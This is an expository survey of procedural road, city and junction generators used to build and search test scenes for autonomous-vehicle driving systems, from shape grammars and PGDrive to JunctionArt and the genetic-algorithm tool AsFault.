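On a façade 14 metres wide, the program divides 14 by 3 and rounds up to get five tiles, each 2.8 metres wide. Each window stays 1.2 metres wide, and the walls on either side share the remaining 1.6 metres. With four floors, the façade has 20 windows. On a façade 8 metres wide, the same six rules give three tiles per floor and 12 windows.

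When a building consists of several volumes, a window may end up half buried in the wall of a neighbouring wing. CGA shape therefore has rules that depend on the surroundings. A window becomes plain wall if another volume overlaps it, and the entrance goes only on a side that is visible from the street. Other rules align the floors of adjoining volumes. These rules work only if the volumes already exist, so the program rewrites one shape at a time and finishes the coarse shapes before it starts on the details.

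Random choices in the rules vary the buildings. In one of Müller and colleagues' examples, a side wing has a 50 per cent chance of being as tall as the main block, a 30 per cent chance of being lower, and a 20 per cent chance of being left out. Four rules of this kind produce many different office buildings.

The researchers also rebuilt ancient Pompeii from real ground plans, using 190 rules and 36 ready-made objects such as roof bricks and capitals. The same approach can improve a driving-test scene imported from map data, which often contains the outlines of buildings but not their façades. Müller and colleagues warn, however, that a grammar sometimes produces implausible buildings, especially from arbitrary outlines in map data.

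### Tracing streets through a field

Growing streets one segment at a time gives the designer little control over the result. Chen, Esch and colleagues (2008) criticize Parish and Müller's method for this in *Interactive Procedural Street Modeling*, saying that its street maps often needed a lot of editing and that generating a new map did not guarantee a better one.

Their alternative starts with the directions of the streets. Most districts have two main directions, roughly at right angles to each other. Chen and colleagues store both at every point of the map in a tensor, which here is a small matrix:

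T = R · ( cos 2θ, sin 2θ ; sin 2θ, −cos 2θ )

The semicolon separates the matrix's two rows, and R is the strength of the pattern. One set of streets runs at angle θ and the other at θ + 90 degrees. The formula uses 2θ because a street that runs north also runs south. Turning the street by 180 degrees changes 2θ by 360 degrees, which leaves the matrix the same.

The designer places patterns such as a grid or a set of rings on the map, and the program adds up their matrices, giving nearby patterns more weight. For example, streets run at 15 degrees halfway between two equally strong grids at 0 and 30 degrees. The program can also align the streets with a coastline or a hillside, or rotate them slightly at random so they look less regular.

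The program then traces a street from a starting point, following one direction until the street reaches the edge of the map, comes too close to another street, or meets some other stopping condition. It picks a new starting point on that street, a set distance from the first, traces a street from there in the other direction, and repeats the process. Since the two sets of streets cross by design, loops and crossings appear without the special checks an L-system needs. Some streets would still stop just short of another, so the program looks a little further ahead for something to join.

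Chen and colleagues could lay out a city in about five minutes, and they spent another 30 to 60 minutes adjusting the details of some cities. Their street network records the width, markings and lane types of each road, but it leaves out the detailed geometry of intersections, which they describe as a very complex subject. This omission hardly matters for a film, but it matters for a driving test because intersections are where traffic streams meet.

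### TownSim and CruzWay

Real towns contain oddities that no planner intended, and *TownSim* (Song and Whitehead, 2019) tries to reproduce them by simulating the inhabitants. Song and Whitehead had autonomous vehicle tests in mind and saw three faults in earlier generators: the roads looked too tidy, traffic simulators could not load them, and nobody had measured how the settings affected the results.

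TownSim starts with a small settlement near water and 100 simulated inhabitants, or agents. In each step, every agent uses some supplies, travels to gather more, trades if it can and looks for a building to rest in. Each trip raises the "prosperity" of the agent's destination and the "traffic" halfway along its path. Both values decay over time, so only places that agents keep visiting become prosperous. When the prosperity of a neighbourhood passes a threshold, the program may build a road there. The default thresholds are 10 for a major road, 400 for a minor road and 1,000 for a bridge. The program also shifts some roads slightly to run exactly north–south or east–west, so a town usually has both regular and irregular districts.

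Song and Whitehead tested the settings by generating 30 maps for each value. A stronger shift gave more grid-like streets, and a larger travel range gave more sprawling towns. When they raised the threshold for bridges to 5,000, the roads seemed to avoid the water. Tests like these let a tester choose settings deliberately. With the default travel range, however, all the agents died early in two of the 30 runs, leaving only a few pieces of road.

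Paranjape, Jawad and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Architecture for Procedural Generation of Towns, Intersections and Scenarios*, made TownSim part of CruzWay, a simulation environment for testing autonomous vehicles. A town passes through several programs before anyone can drive in it:

1. TownSim grows a town. Alternatively, a program called IntGen makes a single intersection from settings such as the number of roads and lanes. The output lists the roads and how they connect, but not their exact shapes.
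2. A modified version of Netgenerate, a tool that belongs to the traffic simulator SUMO, works out the coordinates of the roads, the outlines of the intersections, the pavements and the pedestrian crossings.
3. Another program turns this file into 3D surfaces in the game engine Unreal. It also creates paths for cars to follow and a map of where pedestrians can walk.
4. CruzWay adds cars and pedestrians at positions given in a short description of the scenario.

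A behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, controls each car and pedestrian. A car accelerates to a set speed and holds it unless it is near a stop sign or the end of its path. At the end, it picks a connecting path at random. Pedestrians look for the route with the lowest total penalty, and walking on the road carries a higher penalty than walking on the pavement. If the detour to a crossing is long enough, they cross elsewhere, so the tester does not need a separate script for jaywalking. CruzWay ran more than 75 such cars at once in real time.

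The 2020 version of CruzWay generated stop signs only for single intersections, not for whole towns, and could not yet mix cautious and aggressive drivers in one scenario. Paranjape and colleagues also did not test a driving system in it, so they showed that a program can add moving traffic to a grown town, but not that such towns expose more faults than hand-built ones.

### Scenery for driving simulators

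Companies that build scenes for driving simulators use many of the same techniques, but several start from existing roads. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements, which also serve as advertising. A common tool is Houdini, a 3D program in which an artist sets up a chain of operations and can rerun it whenever the input changes.

In 80.lv's interview *Creating Simulations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Freek Hoekstra, an artist at the simulation software company Applied Intuition, says that the company's program first joins lanes into one road surface. It then adds pavements beside the road, fills the remaining space with buildings, trees and car parks, and applies the materials. The lanes may come from a lane-level map, OpenStreetMap or a generated layout. According to Hoekstra, some of the company's maps cover well over 50 square kilometres. Parish and Müller's program also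 places roads before buildings, but it grows the roads from population data and does not produce lanes.

In a 2019 company statement, Applied Intuition said it could reroute a road and have the new landscape ready in about three minutes. The landscape was for a virtual-reality ride at the Tokyo Motor Show, so the figure is evidence of how quickly rules can rebuild scenery around a road, but not of how well the scenery works in a test. Orlova's *Procedural City Generation for Self Driving Vehicles* describes similar work with Houdini and Unreal at another vendor, Parallel Domain, whose customers use the images to train vision systems.

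BMW divides the work in the same way. According to Cao (2023), in *Virtual World Generation for BMW Driving Simulation*, its simulation centre places buildings and plants procedurally, based on the type of area, while people model the road networks by hand. Cao calls the manual modelling "not scalable" and suitable only for special studies with long lead times. This account is more persuasive than the vendors' because it comes from a user and describes a problem the tools had not solved. The centre mainly studies human drivers, but its roads use the OpenDRIVE format, which many tests of driving systems also need.

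Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, uses procedural methods for traffic as well as scenery. *A Procedural Production System for Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, presented by Serritella, Lundqvist and colleagues at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2024, describes the company's system as adapted from film production methods and as a key part of Aurora's approach to testing. The conference programme also includes Alba, a program that simulates what cameras, lidar and radar detect in such scenes (ACM SIGGRAPH, 2024).

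An earlier company statement, Aurora's *Scaling Simulation* (2021), gives the example of a program that searches an existing map for places where vehicles merge onto a highway. The program places the truck or car under test 250 to 500 metres before the merge, on a road with a speed limit above 50 miles per hour. It then adds other vehicles, varying their number, type and behaviour, from drivers who keep a comfortable distance to drivers who cut in. Aurora says it generated more than 100,000 scenarios in a few hours. All of them are variations on highway merges at places on the existing map, so the number does not measure coverage. The company still builds scenarios by hand when a test needs carefully chosen pass criteria.

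The methods remain in use. Aurora's *3D Technical Director*, a job notice from October 2025, lists Houdini and procedural modelling among the required skills.

### Missing lanes and side effects

Rewriting rules are most useful for generating the surroundings of a road. To test whether a driving system notices cars coming out of a side street, a tester can use the rules to generate a hundred different buildings for the corner, each with different shadows and a different effect on the camera's view. Small mistakes, such as a window in an odd place, rarely make a test unfair.

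The roads have to meet stricter requirements. A crossroads that needs twelve lane paths in an OpenDRIVE file is just a point where four lines meet in Parish and Müller's street map. The lanes and their connections must be added with another program, as in CruzWay, or the junction must be assembled from parts that already contain them.

Another weakness is that CityEngine in 2001 and TownSim both built bends from straight segments, although CityEngine smoothed the sharpest turns afterwards. If a program approximates a bend of 50-metre radius with segments 10 metres long, the road turns by 10/50 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, at every joint. A driving system that swerves at a joint may be reacting to a kink that road engineers would not build.

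Small changes to the rules can also have large effects. Müller and colleagues warn that carelessly written rules may have unwanted side effects and be hard for anyone but their author to understand. In the façade example, a wall 9 metres wide has three windows per floor when the spacing is 3 metres but four when it is 2.9 metres. If a rule makes one street a metre shorter, that street may end too far from the next road to join it, leaving a dead end. Later streets that would have met the missing stretch continue past it instead, so the change can spread through the whole district.

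Changing the rules can undermine repeat testing. Suppose a tester finds a failure and saves the town's seed. A programmer then adds a rule that uses one extra random number, for example to vary the height of kerbs. Every later choice now receives a different number, so the same seed produces a different town. The failure may disappear even though nobody has repaired the driving system. Saving the finished scene along with the seed is safer.

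## Assembling lane-level roads from parameterised pieces

Some generators build maps from pieces of road that already contain lanes, markings and the links between lanes, so no other program has to add them afterwards. The generator repeatedly picks a piece, chooses its dimensions and joins it to the map.

### Blocks and sockets in PGDrive

PGDrive, a simulator for training neural networks to drive, builds its maps this way. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, call the pieces blocks and define seven types:

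- a straight road
- a curve, either circular or with a gradual change of curvature
- a ramp, with an extra lane for speeding up or slowing down
- a fork, which adds lanes to the main road or takes them away
- a T-junction
- a four-way junction
- a roundabout with four exits

Each type of block has its own adjustable parameters, such as the number of lanes, their width or the turning radius, and each parameter has limits. Each block has at least one socket, a short stretch of straight road where another block can attach. A T-junction has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

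The program adds one block at a time:

1. It picks a block type at random and draws values for the parameters.
2. It picks a free socket on the existing map and rotates the new block to fit.
3. It checks whether the new block crosses any road already on the map. If not, the block stays.
4. If the block does cross a road, the program discards it and tries another, up to a set number of attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, the program removes the previous block too and continues from there.

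The last step is called backtracking. If a road curls inwards until its only free socket faces another road a few metres away, no block will fit there, but the program can remove the last curve and draw a different one. Without backtracking or repeated attempts, it would have to discard the whole map the first time a block didn't fit. If each block after the first had a 60 per cent chance of fitting, only about 1 per cent of ten-block maps (0.6⁹) would succeed.

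The user can specify the number of blocks or their exact order. PGDrive's documentation page *Environment Configuration* assigns each block type a letter, so SCrRX means a straight road, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and a four-way junction. The dimensions still vary, so a tester can produce a hundred versions of the same sequence. The page lists the fork as unfinished, so users could not yet generate all seven types.

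### Driving on unseen maps

Li and colleagues used these maps to test whether a neural network trained on a few roads can drive on others. The networks learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress, speed and reaching the destination, and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. The networks received simulated distance measurements and information about the car, the route and nearby traffic, so the experiment did not test camera vision.

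The researchers trained separate networks on sets of 1 to 1,000 maps and tested them all on the same unseen maps. They repeated each experiment five times with each of two learning algorithms. A network trained on a single map drove well on that map but badly on unseen ones. Success on unseen maps rose with the number of training maps, and with the larger sets it matched success in training.

In another experiment, one network trained on 300 maps of a single block each, and another on 100 maps of three blocks each. Both training sets therefore contained 300 blocks, and both networks could drive their training maps. On new three-block maps, however, the network trained on single blocks did worse. A driving system that passes separate tests on a junction and a roundabout can still fail where a roundabout follows a junction.

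The results are good evidence that training on more maps helps. For testing, they are mainly a reason to be wary of small, fixed sets of maps. CARLA had only about ten towns at the time, and a driving system tuned on those towns may pass there because it has adapted to them. New seeds supply maps that nobody has tuned it on. But the unseen maps in this experiment came from the same generator as the training maps, and by default every road had three lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, so the networks had learned to handle new arrangements of familiar pieces.

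PGDrive's successor, MetaDrive, uses the same assembly algorithm but can also import recorded roads and traffic. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) took networks trained on generated maps and tested them on 100 scenes recorded by Waymo. Adding more generated maps to the training no longer helped. They then trained networks on sets of 100 scenes, varying the share of real scenes from none to all. Networks trained with a larger share of real scenes did better on unseen real scenes.

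The generated maps therefore lacked something that the real scenes contained, and adding a thousand more did not supply it. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the roads, because the traffic also differed. Vehicles in the generated scenes reacted to the car under test, while those in the real scenes replayed their recorded movements.

### RoadGen and its 242 templates

Yang and colleagues designed their generator, RoadGen, for testing instead of training. It has eight types of component. Six largely match PGDrive's: straight roads, curves, forks, T-junctions, four-way junctions and roundabouts. RoadGen's fork, unlike PGDrive's, splits one road into two separate roads. The other two components are a "lane switch", where the number of lanes changes, and a U-shaped road.

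Each type comes in several versions with different numbers of lanes, from one to six, and different markings. This gives 242 templates in total. The program fills in a template's length, lane width, starting point and direction. For a curve, it also chooses four points, P₀ to P₃, which define a Bézier curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₃. It leaves P₀ in the direction of P₁ and reaches P₃ from the direction of P₂. A curve can therefore continue smoothly from the previous road if P₁ lies straight ahead of that road's end.

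RoadGen counts how often it has used each template and starts each map with one of the least used. It keeps a queue of open road ends. For each end, it randomly extends the road or leaves it as it is, except that it always extends the last one in the queue. To extend a road, it lists the templates whose lanes and markings match and tries the least-used one first. If that piece would overlap the map, it tries the next. Unlike PGDrive, it never removes a piece it has placed, so a map can end early if the open ends run out.

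Finally, RoadGen removes duplicate layouts. It compares the types of component that meet at each connection, and treats two layouts as duplicates if every kind of connection in one also occurs in the other. This test is rather crude, and can discard layouts that offer different routes. For example, a four-way junction with three straight roads attached contains only connections between a junction and a straight road. So does a chain of straight road, junction, straight road, junction, so RoadGen would discard one of the two. The test also ignores dimensions, so it treats a gentle curve and a sharp one as the same.

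Yang and colleagues ran RoadGen for 24 hours at each of five map sizes and compared it with a program that selected and connected the same components at random. The table gives averages over five runs. For a sample of RoadGen's layouts, the last column shows how many the road editor RoadRunner could turn into 3D scenes.

| Components per map | Distinct layouts, RoadGen | Distinct layouts, random | Share distinct, RoadGen | Share distinct, random | Usable 3D scenes, RoadGen |
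|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 390 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 96% |
| 5 | 580 | 558 | 0.516 | 0.424 | 96% |
| 6 | 549 | 530 | 0.629 | 0.534 | 95% |
| 7 | 571 | 551 | 0.666 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 8 | 458 | 432 | 0.602 | 0.527 | 92% |

RoadGen produced 3.9 per cent more distinct layouts than random assembly on average, a statistically significant but small gain. The gain is small because RoadGen's selection rule reduces duplicates but takes time to compute, so it makes fewer maps in total. Dividing the number of distinct layouts by their share of the total gives about 2,600 four-component maps in a day for random assembly and about 2,160 for RoadGen.

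The rule made a much bigger difference to how soon every template appeared. RoadGen used all 242 in 1.24 hours on average, while random assembly needed 7.75 hours. Probability explains most of this difference. If every template is equally likely, a program that picks at random needs about 1,470 picks on average to use them all, or 242 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/242), because nearly every pick towards the end repeats an earlier one. A program that always picks an unused template needs only 242, about a sixth as many. This is a good reason to prefer RoadGen for a tester with an hour of computing time, but it hardly matters over a full day.

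The failed 3D scenes all came from U-shaped roads that bent too sharply. Yang and colleagues converted the successful scenes into maps for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and ran Apollo together with a simulator. Apollo could plan routes on every map, and all the joint simulations worked. So 92 to 96 per cent of the sampled layouts were usable, though a person still had to set the start and destination in each scene. The researchers did not report whether the roads exposed any faults in Apollo.

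### Why assembled maps have dead ends

PGDrive and RoadGen attach each new piece to the map at only one point, and neither joins nearby open ends. The pieces therefore form a tree, with only one route between any two places except where a single piece, such as a roundabout, contains a loop.

Joining n blocks takes n − 1 connections, and each connection uses two sockets. A map made of five four-way junctions has 20 sockets and uses 8 of them, which leaves 12 roads as dead ends. A tester can use such a map to check lane keeping or turning, but not whether the driving system can choose between two routes or find another way after missing a turn.

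*RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) measured this on maps with 35 to 40 nodes, counting junctions, road ends and turning points as nodes. Dead ends made up 43.0 per cent of the nodes on MetaDrive's maps and 12.8 per cent on RoadGen's. Loops contained 50.5 per cent of the nodes on MetaDrive's maps and none on RoadGen's. Since both systems have roundabouts, the researchers may have divided the two systems' pieces into nodes differently.

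They also measured the gaps between lane ends that should meet, which averaged 8.17 metres for MetaDrive and 4.80 metres for RoadGen. These figures are hard to reconcile with methods that line up the ends of each piece, and with Apollo's success in planning routes on RoadGen's maps. Converting the maps for comparison may have introduced some of the gaps. The researchers were also promoting their own generator, which had an average gap of 0.24 metres. Their finding that RoadGen's maps rarely grew beyond about 60 nodes is easier to accept, because it follows from the algorithm, which ran out of open ends.

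### How JunctionArt builds a network

JunctionArt, the generator by Muktadir and colleagues, works in four stages. It lays out the whole network first, then fits the junctions into it.

The first stage starts from control lines, which mark where the finished map must have a road. A person can draw them, or the program can create them by repeatedly shifting the ends of the previous line by random amounts. The program then places control points along pairs of lines and adds roads that connect points on one line to points on the other. It often makes a new road parallel or perpendicular to the last one, because real streets tend to follow this pattern. It also merges points that are too close together. Two neighbouring connecting roads and the control lines they join enclose a block, so the program creates loops without an extra step.

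The second stage sets the number of lanes. Each side of a road can have up to three lanes, and at least one side must have a lane. In the researchers' tests of junction shapes, each side of an ordinary road had a 15 per cent chance of having no lanes, 60 per cent of having one, 20 per cent of having two and 5 per cent of having three. If the program draws the two sides independently and redraws when both are empty, about 26 per cent of these roads are one-way.

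The third stage turns each control point into a junction. The program first decides where each road should stop. If the lanes of neighbouring roads overlap there, it moves the stopping points outwards by up to 50 metres. Then it draws a path across the junction for each connection between lanes, following three rules:

- Every incoming lane must lead to at least one outgoing lane.
- Lanes must not merge or cross inside the junction.
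- There must be at least as many outgoing lanes as incoming ones, since otherwise some lanes would have to merge.

If two lanes enter and three lead away, one of the entering lanes has to split. The program splits the lane nearest the middle of the road or the one nearest the edge, or picks between the two at random. The ban on crossing seems to apply only to lanes that enter from the same road, because paths from different roads overlap in the finished junctions. Muktadir and colleagues measure the area of this overlap.

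These rules may force the program to add or remove a lane at one end of a road, which might then leave one junction with two lanes and reach the next with three. The fourth stage repairs the mismatch by splitting or merging lanes along the road. It then adds the markings and saves the map as an OpenDRIVE file. The researchers loaded one of their maps into CARLA, RoadRunner and esmini, a small open-source simulator, and the roads and lanes kept their layout in all three.

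### Why large maps fail more often

A validator discards the whole map if any junction contains an extremely sharp turn. Muktadir and colleagues counted how many attempts JunctionArt needed to produce 50 valid maps of each kind:

| Size and lanes | Attempts for 50 valid maps | Yield | Time per valid map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m square, two lanes | 50 | 100% | 0.34 s |
| 500 m square, random lanes | 50 | 100% | 0.40 s |
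| 1 km square, two lanes | 50 | 100% | 1.46 s |
| 1 km square, random lanes | 50 | 100% | 1.68 s |
| 5 km square, two lanes | 163 | 31% | 89 s |
| 5 km square, random lanes | 302 | 17% | 147 s |

On the largest maps, each attempt took about 25 seconds, whether the lanes were random or not. Random lanes took longer per valid map only because more attempts failed.

A small risk of failure at each junction can greatly reduce the share of maps that are valid. If each junction is valid with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a map with 10 junctions is valid 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the time, but a map with 180 junctions is valid 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 per cent, of the time. RoadGen's success rates fit the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found that 96 per cent of four-component maps and 92 per cent of eight-component maps worked, as expected if each component has a 99 per cent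 chance of working.

For JunctionArt, however, this cannot be the whole explanation. A 5-kilometre square has 25 times the area of a 1-kilometre square. If the number of junctions grows with the area and the risk of failure at each stays the same, the 17 per cent yield on the large maps implies a yield of about 93 per cent on the 1-kilometre maps. JunctionArt produced 50 valid 1-kilometre maps in a row, which would have only about a 3 per cent chance of happening at that yield. Each junction on the large maps was therefore probably more likely to fail too. Muktadir and colleagues say that larger maps contain more variation, which would increase that risk.

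In the example with 180 junctions, a program that discards whole maps has to build about 1,100 junctions for every valid map. Replacing only the bad junctions would reduce that to about 182. But a new junction may need a different number of lanes on the roads leading to it, which can affect the next junction. The researchers suggest using a constraint solver to find workable lane counts before building any junctions, but had not done this.

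Discarding whole maps also skews the mix, as rejecting traffic scenes does. The remaining maps tend to be more ordinary, which is a drawback for a generator meant to produce unusual junctions.

### Roundabouts that fit their surroundings

A roundabout is harder to fit into an existing network than a straight road because several roads have to meet it at once. In *Procedural Generation of Complex Roundabouts for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Ikram, Muktadir and Whitehead (2023) criticize PGDrive for always attaching four roads at right angles and varying only the radius. Their generator, an extension of JunctionArt, starts from the roads, taking each one's end position, direction and number of lanes on each side.

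The program first finds the circle that best fits the road ends and places the roundabout at its centre. It sets the roundabout's radius to 0.4 times the distance from the centre to the nearest road end. If the ends are 40, 42, 45 and 50 metres away, the radius is 16 metres, which leaves at least 24 metres for each approach.

Next, the program divides the circle into many short roads, because OpenDRIVE allows roads to connect only at their ends. If the circle were just two half-circles, all the approach roads would have to connect at the same two points and would overlap. The program can also use smoothly varying random numbers to shift the points between the short roads slightly, so that the roundabout is no longer a perfect circle and a car has to keep adjusting its steering.

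Finally, the program extends the approach roads towards the circle. If a road arrives at a slant, connecting it to the nearest point on the circle may produce overlapping roads. The program therefore uses the angle between the road's direction and the direction to the centre to choose the connection point and the length of the approach.

The generator can also make turbo roundabouts, whose spiral lanes keep drivers from changing lanes on the way round. It builds two half-circles, slides them apart along a line and connects them with short straight roads.

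Ikram and colleagues generated 20 random roundabouts for each number of approach roads and found that the radius varied both between roundabouts and within each one. They also generated 30 roundabouts from the same three approach roads, and each had a different shape. Their only evidence of realism is a visual comparison with one real roundabout in Santa Cruz, California. They did not test a driving system, and the generator cannot yet make slip roads, which let traffic turn off without entering the circle.

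### Shapes outside the library

Whether a generator can reproduce the fork in Yosemite Valley depends on its pieces. Muktadir and colleagues cite a Reddit post for the crashes there, so the details are anecdotal. PGDrive's fork only changes the number of lanes on a road, so it would not reproduce the site. RoadGen's fork comes closer because it splits the road in two. JunctionArt can produce a similar layout when a one-way road meets a Y-shaped junction. But RoadGen and JunctionArt generate only roads, so a tester would have to add the boulder or count leaving the road as a failure.

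JunctionArt can make junctions of three to seven roads at odd angles, including a K-shaped junction like one that Muktadir and colleagues found in San Francisco. They report that their algorithm cannot generate Kelley Square, a junction in Worcester, Massachusetts, but they do not explain which feature prevents it.

Running the program for longer can produce rare junction shapes, but not shapes missing from its code, however widely the dimensions of the pieces vary. A shape that appears in one junction out of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 junctions. Yang and colleagues say that their eight types are not a complete list, and they plan to add more based on the road regulations of different countries. Each addition requires someone to notice that a shape is missing and write the code for it, as Ikram and colleagues did for roundabouts.

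## Searching for roads on which the driving system fails

PGDrive, RoadGen and JunctionArt generate roads without using any results from the driving system. If the system fails on one in a hundred of these roads, a tester who simulates 1,000 of them can expect about ten failures. A search-based generator uses the results of earlier drives to look for roads on which the system is more likely to fail.

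Most of these generators use a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method loosely modelled on evolution:

1. The program encodes roads as lists of numbers and creates a first set, the population, at random.
2. The driving system drives every road in the simulator.
3. The fitness function gives each road a score.
4. The program selects parents, favouring roads with high scores.
5. It recombines parts of two parents into new roads, which is called crossover.
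6. It mutates some of the new roads by changing a number or a segment at random.
7. The new roads form the next population, and the program returns to step 2 until its time runs out.

### One generation by hand

Suppose each road has three segments. S100 is a straight of 100 metres, L60 is a bend that turns the road 60 degrees to the left, and R60 turns it to the right. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, so the middle of the car crosses the edge of the lane when it is 1.75 metres from the lane centre. The score is the greatest distance between the two during the drive. With invented scores, the first population might look like this:

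| Road | Segments | Greatest distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | S50, L30, S50 | 0.3 m |
| B | S100, R90, S20 | 1.1 m |
| C | L60, R60, S30 | 0.9 m |
| D | S20, L20, R20 | 0.2 m |

The car passes all four tests. To select a parent, the program draws two roads at random and keeps the one with the higher score. If it draws A and B, and then C and D, the parents are B and C.

Crossover cuts both parents after the first segment and swaps the remaining segments, which gives two child roads: S100, R60, S30 and L60, R90, S20. Mutation then replaces the last segment of the first child with a left-hand bend, making it S100, R60, L60. The car now reaches the right-hand bend at high speed and has to steer left immediately afterwards. Suppose it strays 1.9 metres on this road, which is a failure, and 1.0 metre on the other child.

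If the next population consists of the two children and their parents, its average score is 1.23 metres, up from 0.63 for the first population. The second child scored slightly lower than B, but such setbacks are common and do little harm, because later rounds of selection tend to drop the weaker roads.

The search would not work if the fitness function recorded only a pass or a failure, because all four original roads would then have the same score and the program would have no basis for selecting B over D.

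### How AsFault builds and scores roads

AsFault applies this loop to lane keeping. Marc Müller (not the Müller of the CGA shape grammar) developed AsFault for a master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The details and numbers below come from that thesis unless another source is named.

AsFault's roads are flat and have one lane of fixed width in each direction. They consist of segments, which are either straights of up to 300 metres or turns of up to 120 degrees. Each turn curves around a point, called the pivot, up to 50 metres to one side. The program stores the edges of each lane as polylines, which are chains of short straight lines.

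Every road starts and ends at the edge of a square map. To make a random road, the program starts at the edge, heads inwards and adds random segments until the road leaves the map. Like PGDrive, it backtracks if the road crosses itself. It also rejects any segment that moves the end of the road farther from the point opposite the start. This keeps the road from curling into a corner, but rules out random roads with a long stretch heading back the way they came.

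When a test contains several roads that cross, the program samples routes between two points on the edge of the map and gives the car the longest one.

AsFault has two kinds of crossover. "Join" cuts one road from each parent at a random place and exchanges the ends, as in the example above. "Merge" leaves the roads whole and redistributes them between two networks. Mutation replaces one segment with a new random one and moves the rest of the road to fit. Any of these steps can produce an invalid network, such as one where two roads overlap without properly crossing. The program then tries again, and the chance that it stops trying rises with each attempt. If it has too few new tests, it adds the best old ones.

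The simulator records the car's position four times a second. The fitness function is the largest distance between any recorded position pᵢ and the centre of the lane the car should follow:

fitness = maxᵢ d(pᵢ, lane centre)

Müller chose the maximum instead of the average because a car that stays near the centre for ten minutes and nearly leaves the lane once would have a low average. The recorded position is the middle of the rear axle, so the car can have two wheels over the line without AsFault counting a failure. AsFault counts an unbroken series of positions outside the lane as one failure, however long it lasts.

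### AsFault against random generation

Müller tested the driver built into BeamNG.research, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. This driver, usually called BeamNG.AI, receives the exact shape of the road from the simulator and plans an ideal line along it. An "aggression" setting controls how much of the road the line may use and how hard the car may brake, accelerate and steer. Müller used a careful and a reckless setting.

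Each run evolved a set of 25 tests over 50 generations on a map 2 kilometres square. For comparison, a random generator produced 50 sets of 25 tests, and Müller kept the set with the most failures. The table gives averages over seven runs for single roads and five for networks. A set's diversity is the share of all possible pairs of neighbouring segment types that it contains.

| Test | Driver | Generator | Failures in 25 tests | Diversity |
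|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single road | Careful | Random | 28.4 | 0.30% |
| Single road | Careful | AsFault | 47.0 | 0.13% |
| Single road | Reckless | Random | 25.0 | 0.30% |
| Single road | Reckless | AsFault | 44.3 | 0.14% |
| Several roads | Careful | AsFault | 98.2 | 0.13% |

On single roads, AsFault's tests caused 65 to 77 per cent more failures than the random ones, a statistically significant difference. The reckless driver had fewer failures than the careful one only because each of its departures from the lane lasted longer.

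The comparison favors AsFault more than it appears to, because the random generator had to keep or discard tests in sets of 25, while the search could keep good tests one by one. If Müller had kept the best 25 of all 1,250 random tests, random generation would have scored higher, perhaps much higher. The result for networks of several roads has no random baseline. Networks roughly doubled the number of failures, but they also gave the car longer routes, and at some crossings BeamNG.AI turned into the wrong lane.

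The method's main weakness is a lack of diversity. AsFault's sets contained fewer than half as many kinds of segment pair as the random sets, and most failures began on sharp, narrow turns, so many of the additional failures may be repeats of one fault. A repair team would learn less from 47 reports of the same problem in sharp turns than from 47 reports of different problems.

Müller tried to discourage near-duplicates by multiplying each test's fitness by its uniqueness, which is one minus its average similarity to the other tests. The similarity of two tests is the number of segment pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either. If two tests have ten pairs each and share six, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. On the large map, diversity rose only from 0.13 to 0.16 per cent and failures fell from 98.2 to 72.4. Müller reports neither change as significant, although the fall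 in failures looks large next to standard deviations of about ten. The categories were probably too fine. If two similar bends fall into different categories, the tests share no pairs and both keep their full scores.

*K-DAsFault* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a student replication, removed near-duplicate road networks altogether. It described each network by the total length of road at each curvature, and admitted a new network only if it differed enough from all existing ones. This description ignores the order of bends and straights, so a road with two opposite bends in a row counts as a duplicate of one with a long straight between the same bends, even though the second road is much easier to drive.

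The published version of AsFault added a second driving system, DeepDriving, in which a neural network estimates the car's position on the road from camera images and a rule-based controller steers. *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Mueller and Fraser, 2019) reports up to twice as many lane departures as with random tests. The second system matters more than the exact ratio, because it shows that the method also works on a driver that lacks a perfect description of the road.

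A single-road run took about 34 hours on a consumer PC, 33 of them spent on simulation. However, in the network experiments, most of the increase in failures came in the first 15 generations, so a tester could stop much earlier.

### Encodings for smoother roads

Later tools changed how the program represents a road. The simplest representation is a list of points on the map, but moving one point sideways bends the road towards the point, around it and back again, so a few random changes leave the road full of kinks.

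Frenetic, a tool from 2021, encodes a road as a list of curvatures at regular distances. The direction θ of the road then follows from one step to the next:

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢ · Δs

Here κᵢ is the curvature at step i and Δs is the length of a step. With steps of 10 metres, the list 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0 describes a bend of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, with a straight on either side. If a mutation raises one 0.02 to 0.04, the bend tightens and the rest of the road keeps its shape. Crossover also preserves the shape of each bend, because it only exchanges parts of two lists.

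However, a small change near the start moves everything after it. Raising that one curvature turns the rest of the road by 0.2 radians, which moves a point 100 metres farther on by about 20 metres. The road may then leave the map or cross itself. Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, found that about 26 per cent of Frenetic's roads were invalid in their two-hour test, mostly because turns were too sharp.

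*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) describes a later version, FreneticV, as an attempt to produce fewer invalid roads. The attempt succeeded, and fewer than one in 400 of its roads was invalid in the competition described in *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022).

Other tools evolve the points that define Bézier curves like those in RoadGen. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) reports that this approach found at least one failure in every trial. It was less reliable in the competition that year, where one version found more than 80 failures in some runs and none in others.

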